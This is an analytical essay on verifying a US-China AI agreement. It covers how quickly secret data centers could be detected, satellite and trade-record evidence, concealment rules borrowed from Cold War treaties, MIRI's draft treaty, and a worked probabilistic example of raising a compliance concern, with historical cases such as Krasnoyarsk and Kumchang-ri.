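GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch's database. The table uses construction times of 12, 24 and 43 months, plus an assumed three months for training. The last row uses a delay of about four years, as with the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

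| Time from the start of construction to discovery | Warning if construction takes 12 months | If it takes 24 months | If it takes 43 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 34 months |
| 24 months | 9 months too late | 3 months | 22 months |
| 48 months | 33 months too late | 21 months too late | 2 months too late |

A delay in detection as long as the one at Krasnoyarsk would be too long in every case. The Americans found the radar before it was finished, but after the same delay a data center would have been completed and its first model trained. The warning time could also be shorter than in the table, because large data centers open in stages and the owner could start training before the last building was ready. If the site had been finished before the agreement took effect, there would be no construction to watch.

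Discovering a hidden project would also be only the first step. The SA-5 question took more than a year to reach the commission in Geneva. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, after a one-year delay AI models would be able to handle tasks about ten times as long.

Parshall proposes a deadline of about two years for discovering secret training. His reason is that a training run shouldn't last too long, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. The longest run worth starting is:

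T = 1 ÷ (growth in chip value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Growth in chip value measures how much more computing a dollar buys each year, and growth in algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing a given result needs. Parshall uses annual rates of 6, 50 and 3 percent. As continuous growth rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, so T, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 740 days. A secret model also loses its value at about this pace, so discovering it much later would do little good.

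Those growth rates assume an agreement that has already slowed AI progress. By Parshall's figures, the computing power a dollar buys now grows 1.37-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. At those rates, T falls to about eight and a half months, and growth in spending would shorten it further. An agreement that slowed research would therefore give the parties more time to catch violations.

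Technical progress also makes secret sites smaller. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. They cite annual improvements of threefold in algorithms and 1.6-fold in chips' computing per watt. If both continued, a run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need about 21 megawatts in a year and 4 megawatts in two, which is well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. If the chips stayed the same and only the algorithms improved, the run would need 10 megawatts after a little over two years.

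Scher and Thiergart note that the best models may still come from whoever has the most compute, because better methods help large projects too. A small secret site might therefore matter less to an agreement concerned only with the most capable models. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a state that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A larger hidden share would presumably shorten that time, so the estimate depends on finding nearly every existing chip at the start, which Nvidia struggled to do even for Megaspeed.

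## Would both sides see equally well, and what rules would protect their view?

The United States and China would begin an AI agreement with different information about each other. Both have satellites good enough to watch the largest data centers. China can learn a great deal about American sites from public documents, while the United States knows more about the chip trade and about data centers in other countries. The Cold War rules on observation protected satellites and similar equipment, so copying those rules into an AI agreement would leave many of these other sources unprotected.

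### What each country can learn about the other

Satellites give the United States and China the most equal view of any source. According to Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of how new technology affects arms control, the US government has largely lost its former near-monopoly on high-quality images from space. China has its own reconnaissance satellites, and the Chinese company Chang Guang sells images that show objects less than a meter across. Both countries also have radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, the conditions that helped delay the discovery of the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

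The best American cameras may still be sharper. In August 2019 Donald Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch. Outside analysts worked out that it probably came from a KH-11 reconnaissance satellite with a resolution of 10 centimeters or better (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). But an analyst can identify most cooling equipment at a resolution of 30 to 50 centimeters, so the difference matters less at a data center than at a missile base.

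China has the advantage in public documents. A Chinese analyst can read the permit for Google's cooling towers in Omaha, the quarterly accounts of American companies and the local news in Memphis. The American record has gaps, because developers often buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Chinese records are thinner but still useful. Epoch AI used a local government notice in its study of Huawei's site at Horinger, and C4ADS found restricted chips in Chinese procurement records. But Chinese officials can stop publishing such records. In 2023, Chinese providers of company and academic databases restricted what foreign users could see.

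The United States can see the chip trade better than China can. China can estimate the American total from company accounts, but it doesn't have the US government's export licensing files. This advantage shrinks as Chinese companies buy more chips from Huawei.

Spies are hard to compare because their successes rarely become public. China seems to be a difficult target, since it reportedly killed or imprisoned many of the CIA's informants there in the early 2010s. American AI companies are large private employers and probably easier to penetrate. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The case was about trade secrets, but such files would also help a government estimate how much compute a rival had.

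### Data centers in other countries

A government can learn about a foreign data center from the operator if the operator is one of its own companies. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 48 percent of the projects by investment value, and Chinese companies operated 5 percent.

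The Chinese figure, which includes projects in China itself, is probably too low. Richardson and colleagues say that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, and that the gaps are especially large for China. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value. Even so, the United States could probably get records from more foreign sites than China could.

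Sometimes each government would have only part of the information. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Washington may know from export licenses which chips are in the building, and Beijing can ask the Chinese company what it is doing with them. Malaysia could inspect the site, but might not want to offend either government. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have to deal with such sites even though the host country hadn't signed it.

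### Pictures that anyone can buy

Commercial images could make accusations easier to prove. A government that finds a violation with a secret satellite may be unwilling to publish the picture, so other countries have to take its word. Vaynman notes that it could instead publish a commercial image of the same place. That would have helped little with the 9M729 missile, because that case depended on linking two series of tests, but it would help in a dispute about an undeclared building.

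The drawback is that the observed state also knows what commercial cameras can see. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of a reconnaissance satellite and could use them to hide things from it. Congressional leaders asked whether the United States could still verify SALT II. Today the owner of a secret data center could buy a picture of the site to check whether the camouflage worked. Vaynman thinks that knowing how much others can see could either help a government hide things or convince it that hiding is futile.

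Relying on commercial images is also less secure than owning a satellite. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from commercial images supplied through an American government program. China could manage without American suppliers, but a smaller party to an AI agreement might not.

### The rules that protected observation

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and a matching article of the Interim Agreement banned interference with national technical means and deliberate concealment from them. Both articles protected these means only when a state used them in ways consistent with international law, so they did not permit either country to fly a spy plane over the other. Vaynman notes that governments generally take the protected equipment to mean satellites, not airplanes or drones. The articles did not protect human spies either.

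The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, even though it blocked the view from satellites. But this exemption did not define how much a practice could change before it became a new one, which was part of the problem with the enlarged shelters over Minuteman silos.

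These rules were useful because the agreements limited objects that satellites could count. Digging one Minuteman silo, about 80 feet deep and 25 feet wide, produced roughly 40,000 cubic feet of earth, according to Morić and Korda. Silos are still hard to hide. In 2021 several teams of private analysts found hundreds of new ones in northern China within two months.

### Monitoring without inspectors

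Cooperative measures go further than a promise not to hide things. Under the INF Treaty, for example, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the shelter roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The other side had six hours to bring the missiles into the open, where satellites could photograph them.

Morić and Korda proposed a much broader system of this kind, which they call "cooperative technical means", in a November 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists. Russia opposed intrusive inspections, so they asked how much two countries could verify without any. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume their data exchanges and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each year one side could choose a number of silos or docked submarines, and the other would open the doors or hatches while a satellite passed over.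 Crews could cover any parts inside that the agreement didn't limit. Codes painted on bombers and mobile launchers would make them easier to count.

Warheads would be harder to count. The two sides could count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, as New START did with bombers. Or crews could uncover the top of a missile in view of a satellite, which would show the most warheads it could be carrying but not whether any were decoys. Morić and Korda also want a body like New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle practical questions.

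Their examples show that cameras may not be good enough. In a commercial image of open submarine hatches, they could not tell whether the round shapes inside were missile canisters or seals to keep water out. Government satellites would presumably take clearer pictures, but those pictures would again be secret.

Recent experience supports the proposal for launchers more than for warheads. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In January 2025, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It was less sure about smaller changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

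### What ended with New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. The United States had not answered by the time the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). That day, Trump called for a new treaty instead, and his administration wanted China to take part. The next day Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Russia then said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). China refused to join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

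The two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites ended too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite is now blinded, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war has no expiry date, but it gives weaker protection than a ban on interference. It requires each side to report signs of interference with its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a protocol negotiated by the SCC to speed up such messages took effect in March 1977.

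No arms treaty between the United States and China has contained such a ban, so an AI agreement would have to introduce one. The ban would also protect military monitoring, because the satellites that photograph data centers also photograph missile bases. Either government might welcome that or consider it too large a concession.

### A draft agreement and the limits that outsiders could check

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), borrows from the ABM Treaty. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they could do so safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments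 did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Within 120 days, each country would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and let others monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small groups of chips would be difficult to find. The table shows their judgments and how long each group would need to reach the banned amount of training. The times are based on their assumption that each H100 achieves half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 10^15 FLOP per second.

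| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | How easy it is to find, according to MIRI | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

Someone with 1,000 H100s could break the main rule in under two weeks. A cluster that size would draw about 1.3 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to find reliably. MIRI's draft supplements satellites with chip tracking, inspections, and asylum for whistleblowers. It also restricts research into better AI methods, and such research may involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

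The draft is meant to make up for differences in what the United States and China can learn. Its technical body would have to pass everything it received to both countries, unfiltered, and each would also run its own verification effort. China would then have the same official chip records as the United States, though not the same intelligence.

An agreement that relied mainly on outside observation would need different limits. As in 1972, the parties could limit something visible, such as the number of large data halls or the cooling capacity at each site. Such a limit would work best with a wide margin. Under a 300-megawatt cap, an outsider using Epoch AI's method could object to a 600-megawatt site but, given the method's likely error, could not confidently object to one of 350 megawatts.

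Such a cap would also become outdated faster than a limit on silos, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Training limits have a similar weakness. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power. But he points out that a finished model can also gain abilities when users give it more computing time per problem.

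MIRI suggests that the parties could begin with what is visible by declaring sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, then move on to smaller ones. The 1963 test ban took a similar approach by leaving out underground tests. MIRI acknowledges that a state could use the extra time to hide its smaller groups of chips.

### When is a roof concealment?

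The MIRI draft copies the ABM Treaty's bans on interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word, but leaves out the exemption for existing construction practices. Its commentary doesn't discuss the omission, which could matter a good deal. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, for example, and some Chinese data centers have their substations indoors. The old exemption would let the owners keep building this way. Without it, another government could argue that they should have made the equipment visible, although it would still have to show that the concealment was deliberate.

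Even if the exemption were restored, a state could adopt enclosed designs just before signing and then call them an existing practice. Data center design also changes so quickly that an ordinary cooling system might be too new to qualify. The parties could reduce both problems by recording the designs in use on a certain date, much as American analysts recorded Soviet forces in 1972.

Engineering helps somewhat in judging a particular roof. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers must release a lot of hot air. A solid roof just above the fans would trap much of it, so an owner would have little practical reason to build one over working equipment. Walls around the fans are more ordinary because they reduce noise. Temporary covers during construction are also ordinary, if builders remove them when they finish.

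Covering only part of a site can still hide much of its capacity. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with an estimated capacity of about 30 megawatts each. If the owner of a similar building covered three of its towers, an analyst counting the other four would miss about 90 megawatts, enough for roughly 40,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Regulating what a cover hides would be simpler than arguing about why someone built it. For instance, an agreement could allow any roof at a declared site if the owner reported the cooling equipment underneath and, on request, opened or removed the roof so a satellite could see it. Where that was impossible, the owner could show the equipment to an inspector or provide photographs taken before the roof went on. This would protect designs like Amazon's without giving every owner an excuse to hide equipment. At an undeclared site, the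 roof would hardly matter, because failing to declare the site would already be a violation.

The ban on interference would need updating as well. Shining a laser at a satellite would clearly break it, but taking building permits off a public website would not, because a website is not a technical means of the observing state. Vaynman also warns about fake satellite images and about markings designed to make image-recognition software misidentify an object. Painting such markings on a data center would probably count as concealment, but an agreement should explicitly mention false information.

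Spying through computer networks would be harder to protect. A spy agency might learn more by breaking into a data center's network than from any satellite. But if the operator discovered and blocked the intrusion, the agency's government could hardly complain of interference, since few states would agree to protect hacking. Operators also routinely encrypt data sent between sites, and an exemption for existing practices would keep this from causing another dispute like the one over missile telemetry.

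### Better monitoring can be better spying

Vaynman argues that better monitoring does not always make agreements easier to reach. In earlier work, she and Andrew Coe described a trade-off between transparency and security. A state wants evidence that its rival is complying, but that evidence may also help the rival's enemies. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can learn enough about compliance without exposing too much else.

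Watching from outside largely avoids this trade-off. A satellite photographs a base whether or not a treaty exists, so using the pictures for verification adds little risk. Inspections add more because the host has to let someone in. In Vaynman's comparison, the host can control where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are, but cannot stop an inspector from looking around and remembering what is there. She calls the missing safeguard "demonstrable control", the host's ability to confirm what the other side has collected.

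Vaynman argued in 2021 that small satellites make agreements more likely and AI makes them less likely. AI helps a government search its satellite pictures, but it may also find secrets in inspection data that looked harmless when the host agreed to share it. The host can't easily judge this danger because the other government won't reveal how good its AI is. AI has become much stronger since 2021, which makes this worry more serious.

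Daley applies the argument to data centers. The same chips may serve customers one day and a military program the next. Someone checking their records for a banned training run might also learn how a laboratory organizes its work, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could add computing power. Fear of this would lead each side to share less. Critics at home would then call the agreement unverifiable and demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

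The trade-off helps explain why Soviet governments resisted inspectors for so long, and American and Chinese officials have reasons for similar fears. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries were discussing their incident channel amid accusations of AI theft. Such fears are a weak objection to a satellite picture of a cooling tower but a much stronger one to records of what the chips computed, which are the evidence a limit on training would most need.

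### Checking a claim without revealing the rest

One reply is that a visitor to a data center may see less than Vaynman's inspector would at a military base. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. This makes a visit less dangerous but also less useful. The inspector could count chips and cooling units but would need the owner's help to check what the chips were doing.

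Special tools might provide that help without revealing much else. Confidential computing, a set of security features in recent Nvidia chips, can protect data during a calculation while giving an outsider evidence of which program ran. An article in Lawfare argues that the technology is probably good enough to begin verification now, and cites a pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The more cautious Oxford group thinks it works at a limited scale for calculations that aren't very sensitive, but that the most sensitive ones would need much more secure data centers.

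A test between a company and a friendly government also doesn't show that the United States and China would trust the same chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The United States would probably be just as suspicious of evidence from a Huawei chip. Such suspicion is a good reason to use simple, purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have checked, as Harack and colleagues propose. They expect severe political obstacles to rules about AI in mobile weapons, where the host would have even more to hide.

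Some Chinese researchers also favor technical proof. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also supports safety tests that third parties can repeat and records that would show tampering. These ideas address the spying objection, though they would work only at sites where the owner had agreed to use them.

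*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn general aims into specific claims that another country could check. The researchers describe methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they say are at different stages of development. They also want the two countries to find ways of doing verification research that both can trust. The paper does not represent either government's position, but it shows that researchers from both countries can at least agree on what to study.

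Daley proposes that such joint research measure both what each method detects and what else it reveals. He calls the goal "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what the other has kept. Recent research has reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Filtering also couldn't stop an intelligence agency from combining the approved data with what it had learned elsewhere.

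Daley's model for joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments had agreed to ban all tests. The group's work took two decades, and he says an AI version would have to move much faster, in short cycles that could begin with national or unofficial exercises.

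## How would an AI commission raise a concern from this evidence?

In a hypothetical case, two countries, A and B, have an agreement under which each must declare every AI data center that can draw more than 100 megawatts. Their commission, like the SCC, has no inspectors and no power to rule on disputes. In March, A's analysts find three large flat-roofed buildings in a satellite image of B, with cooling towers, backup generators and a substation beside them. They estimate from the cooling equipment that the site, which B has not declared, could draw about 300 megawatts.

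Such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, but B would have had to declare an AI data center even if it used only 150 megawatts. A still doesn't know whether the site is an AI data center.

### Innocent explanations

The table gives five lawful reasons the site might be missing from B's list, with evidence A could look for from outside. Nobody seems to have tested how reliably analysts can tell these sites apart, so the right-hand column is reasoning and not a proven method.

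| Explanation | What A could look for |
|---|---|
| B declared the site under the wrong coordinates | A declared site of similar size where images show only fields |
| It is a factory | Chimneys, storage tanks, and trucks or trains bringing raw materials |
| It is a cryptocurrency mine | Few backup generators, since a mine can simply stop during a power cut |
| It is an ordinary data center | Much more floor space for the same power |
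| It is an AI data center that isn't finished | Cranes, still fans and no vapor over the cooling towers |

A would check the coordinates first, because that takes an afternoon and it would be embarrassing to raise a concern over a clerical error. Under the agreement, even an unfinished site must be declared by the day its first cooling tower starts running, and A's images show moving fans at one building. The site also has more generators than a mine would need, and no raw materials seem to arrive. But an ordinary data center would fit the images too, and so would a chip factory, which needs a lot of cooling and has few visible supplies.

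### How likely is a violation?

Suppose that 5 percent of undeclared sites of this size are violations. Suppose also that this combination of cooling towers, generators and a substation appears at 80 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent sites. Of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be violations, and 40 of those would show the signs. Of the 950 innocent sites, 95 would show them. The chance that a site with the signs is a violation is therefore:

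40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent

An analyst who knows only that the signs appear at 80 percent of violations should not be 80 percent sure that a site with the signs is a violation. Innocent sites are so much more common that even if only a tenth of them show the signs, that tenth outnumbers the violations.

Before asking B anything, A would look for evidence of a different kind. Suppose its trade analysts find that a company near the site imported servers with thousands of AI chips that match no declared data center. Such a record would turn up at 60 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent sites, so it is six times likelier at a violation. Of the 40 violations that show the first signs, 24 would also have the import record, as would 9.5 of the 95 innocent sites, on average:

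24 ÷ (24 + 9.5) ≈ 72 percent

This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, both among innocent sites and among violations. For example, an innocent site with cooling towers must be no more likely than other innocent sites to have an import record. The assumption is doubtful here because an ordinary data center has cooling towers, its owner also imports servers, and customs records may not show clearly which servers contain AI chips. The table shows how much this could matter.

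| Second sign | Violations with both signs | Innocent sites with both signs | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent import record | 24 | 9.5 | 72% |
| An import record that 40% of the remaining innocent sites share | 24 | 38 | 39% |
| Another picture of the same cooling towers | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The 5 percent is the hardest figure to defend because there is no record of violations from which to calculate it. An official who trusted B might start at 1 percent, and one who expected B to cheat might start at 20 percent. Given the same two signs, and assuming the signs are independent, the first official would arrive at 33 percent and the second at 92 percent.

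### Asking before accusing

At 30 percent, seven in ten accusations about sites like this one would be false. At 72 percent, more than one in four still would be. A false accusation would make A less believable next time and might lead B to stop cooperating. One simple rule is to act only when:

chance of a violation > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

If accusing an innocent B does four times as much harm as accusing a guilty B does good, A should accuse only when the probability of a violation is above 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. An unnecessary question is much less harmful. If it does a tenth as much harm as a justified question does good, A should ask when the probability is above 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent. Both 30 and 72 percent lie between these thresholds, so A should ask B about the site but not accuse it of a violation.

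By this rule, A could ask about the site as soon as it had seen the cooling towers. If it always also waited for an import record, it would never raise 26 of the 50 violations. If it asked after the first signs, it would miss only 10, but it would also ask about 95 innocent sites instead of about 10. Buchheim thought that asking about every odd site would lead to madness, and B would probably agree. In this case, A searches the trade records for two weeks and then asks.

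### The 1963 argument over inspections

The two thresholds depend on how much harm a government expects from a false accusation and from a missed violation, which no instrument can measure. American officials faced a similar choice in 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so officials had to decide how many on-site inspections a year would make a ban on all nuclear tests acceptable.

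On 18 February 1963 President Kennedy discussed the problem with his advisers. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), which contains notes by John McCone, the director of central intelligence, mentions about 60 suspicious events a year. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a "sufficiently high probability" of ruling out a significant test. McCone disagreed, arguing in a paper attached to the notes that the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several places, escape detection and learn something useful about weapons. General Maxwell Taylor doubted whether inspectors would find the right spot and reach a conclusion.

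A calculation shows why the evidence alone could not settle this. Suppose that 5 of the 60 events were secret tests and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random. With seven inspections, the chance of visiting at least one of the tests is:

1 − (53 × 52 × 51 × 50 × 49) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 47 percent

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
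| 3 | 23% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% |

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but worse if they could not find where an event took place. The table does not show at what point inspections become adequate.

The American demand fell from 20 inspections in 1960 to seven in February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. An American paper from the Eisenhower years, in an online archive run by the nonprofit ICAAD, had rejected any quota that came from "a purely political decision" and insisted on one based on science. Better seismology may explain part of the later fall. But Daley argues that no technical expert produced the Soviet figure of three or the American figure of seven, and that both were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. McNamara and McCone disagreed even though they had the same intelligence, which supports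 his argument.

The Soviet position had little to do with detection. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as practically spying. On 15 July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to a telegram from the American envoy that the State Department also published. So a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

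The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide how many visits each could demand and how large a hidden site they could tolerate. Critics would find it harder to call the agreement unverifiable if the parties had settled these numbers before the first dispute.

### Wording the question

A's question should lead to an answer that A can check. It might read:

> We have noticed three large buildings at the attached coordinates, with cooling equipment that suggests a capacity well above 100 megawatts. We could not find them in your latest declaration. Please tell us what they are for, how much power they can draw, and whether they contain or will contain AI chips. We are not alleging a violation.

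The wording ties the question to B's duty to declare, so B can't easily dismiss it as a general search for information. The question covers three facts because B could answer a simpler one, such as whether the site is an undeclared AI data center, with a one-word denial. It leaves out the import record, which may have come from an informant. It also avoids the word "violation" until the last sentence, much as the American commissioner's instructions did in 1975.

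A should put the question in writing, with an agreed translation. In late 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American test-ban negotiator, discussed inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department's summary, the Soviets thought he would accept two to four a year, while Dean insisted he had suggested eight to ten. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the lower figure, which he treated as an American offer. Soviet negotiators kept citing the supposed offer after Kennedy corrected him.

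### What A could show

A attaches two commercial satellite images of the site, one from before construction and one from this month. The images reveal nothing about A's own satellites, and any other government can buy an image from a different company to compare with them.

But the pictures support only the first set of signs. An outsider who has seen only the pictures should put the chance of a violation at about 30 percent, while A, which also has the import record, may put it at 72 percent. So A could reasonably expect other governments to support its question, and perhaps a visit, but not sanctions.

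Secret intelligence could be much stronger evidence. An engineer in B who had seen the chips being installed could tell A more than any photograph of the roof, if A could trust him. But A could not quote him without putting him in danger, and other governments would have only A's word, as with the 9M729 missile. A could best use his report to decide which site to photograph and how hard to press. This also carries some risk, because officials who already believe they know the answer may read more into an ordinary picture than an outsider would.

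Daley suggests that when verification methods are tested, a panel that both sides trust should see the sensitive evidence, keep the methods secret, and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. A commission could use a similar panel in a dispute, although A might not want to name its informant even to a trusted panel.

Secret intelligence can also leak in a form that outsiders cannot check. In 1998 an American newspaper reported that thousands of North Koreans were burrowing into a mountain. It quoted unnamed officials who, citing intelligence analysts, said North Korea meant to build a reactor and a plutonium reprocessing plant there. The Defense Department said the story was inaccurate, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*, the press largely ignored the denial and kept repeating the story.

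### The false alarm at Kumchang-ri

The mountain was at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea. A nuclear plant there would have broken the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program. There were reasons to suspect one. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and the United States later learned that the military crew building the site had also built the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The crew had dug out enough earth for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* quotes a South Korean opposition lawmaker who claimed that North Korea would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

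There seemed to be many signs, but they were probably not independent, because any large underground military project would need digging, water, electricity and guards. An army crew good at tunnels would presumably dig them for more than one purpose.

North Korea first said it used the site to store food, according to NTI, and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. The two sides reached an agreement on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that Washington refused to pay for access but promised a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes. Washington also continued to send food aid, which it described as purely humanitarian but critics saw as payment. The administration badly needed the visit because members of Congress had threatened to cut off money for the fuel oil that kept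 the 1994 agreement going.

Fourteen Americans arrived in May and spent three days at the site. They measured and videotaped all the underground areas of the main complex, and crossed them several times by a route they had planned themselves. Their report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes tunnels that were almost all bare rock, with no sign that equipment had ever been there. The United States concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for a reactor in its present form, but that North Korea could adapt the tunnels later with substantial changes.

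The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reported that skeptics thought North Korea might have removed something before the visit, because satellites had detected more vehicles and people at the site. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, answered that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive. The bare rock makes his answer convincing. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

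Satellite images gave the United States good reason to ask about Kumchang-ri, but more images would not have answered the question. The doubt was about what lay underground, so the Americans had to enter the site. Even then, they mainly ruled out possible uses for it, and NTI still lists its status as unknown.

### The answers B might give

In the invented case, B has 30 days to reply. The table gives four possible answers.

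| B's answer | What would close the matter | What would carry it further |
|---|---|---|
| B forgot to declare the site | A declaration, a visit and records of how B has used the chips | Signs of a large training run, or more forgotten sites |
| It is an ordinary data center | A visit that finds few or no AI chips | A refused visit, or heavy truck traffic just before it |
| Three companies own one building each, and each draws less than 100 megawatts | An agreed rule on what counts as one site | B builds more such groups while the talks continue |
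| It is a secret military site | A limited visit, perhaps by people from a third country | B refuses every kind of check |

If B said it had forgotten, the matter could end quietly, although B would still have broken the rule. The argument about three owners is different because A and B would agree on the facts. As with the SS-19, better pictures would not help, so the commission would have to write the missing definition. It could decide, for example, that buildings sharing a substation count as one site.

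A refusal would also be evidence. Suppose that 70 percent of innocent owners would accept a visit within two weeks, but only 10 percent of violators would. An acceptance would lower the chance of a violation from 72 percent to about 27 percent, before anyone had looked inside. A refusal would raise it to about 88 percent, above the threshold for an accusation. But if many of B's innocent sites were secret military ones, perhaps only 30 percent of innocent owners would accept a visit. A refusal would then raise the chance to just 76 percent, below the threshold.

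A visit would have to come quickly. Under the earlier assumptions, the chips at a 300-megawatt site could do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training a day, or about 6 × 10^26 in the six weeks that B has to answer and admit visitors. At Kumchang-ri, about five months passed between the talks of December 1998 and the visit. In that time, the 300-megawatt site could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. An agreement should therefore set deadlines in advance instead of leaving the parties to bargain over each visit.

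Moving quickly would also give B less time to empty the halls. A site this size could hold about 110,000 chips, or roughly 14,000 servers with eight chips each. If a truck carried 100 servers, removing them would take about 140 trips. A would want to photograph the site every day from the moment it asked the question, because B would find that much traffic hard to explain. If the visitors found the halls empty, B would still have to explain the 300 megawatts of cooling.

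If B refused a visit and gave no good reason, A could ask for a special session, take the matter to ministers or publish the commercial images. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on a series of consequences, such as more inspections and the suspension of access to each other's markets. A would then have an agreed next step, which the Reagan administration lacked when it made its charges against Moscow.

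### What US–China channels provide for

The United States and China have no agreed procedure for raising a concern like A's. Before they agreed on their incident channel in September 2026, the American side had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

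Such a channel would be of little use to A, because a hidden data center that works as planned is not an incident, and B would be unlikely to report it. The two governments could ask each other questions through the channel, but nothing they have announced would require an answer.

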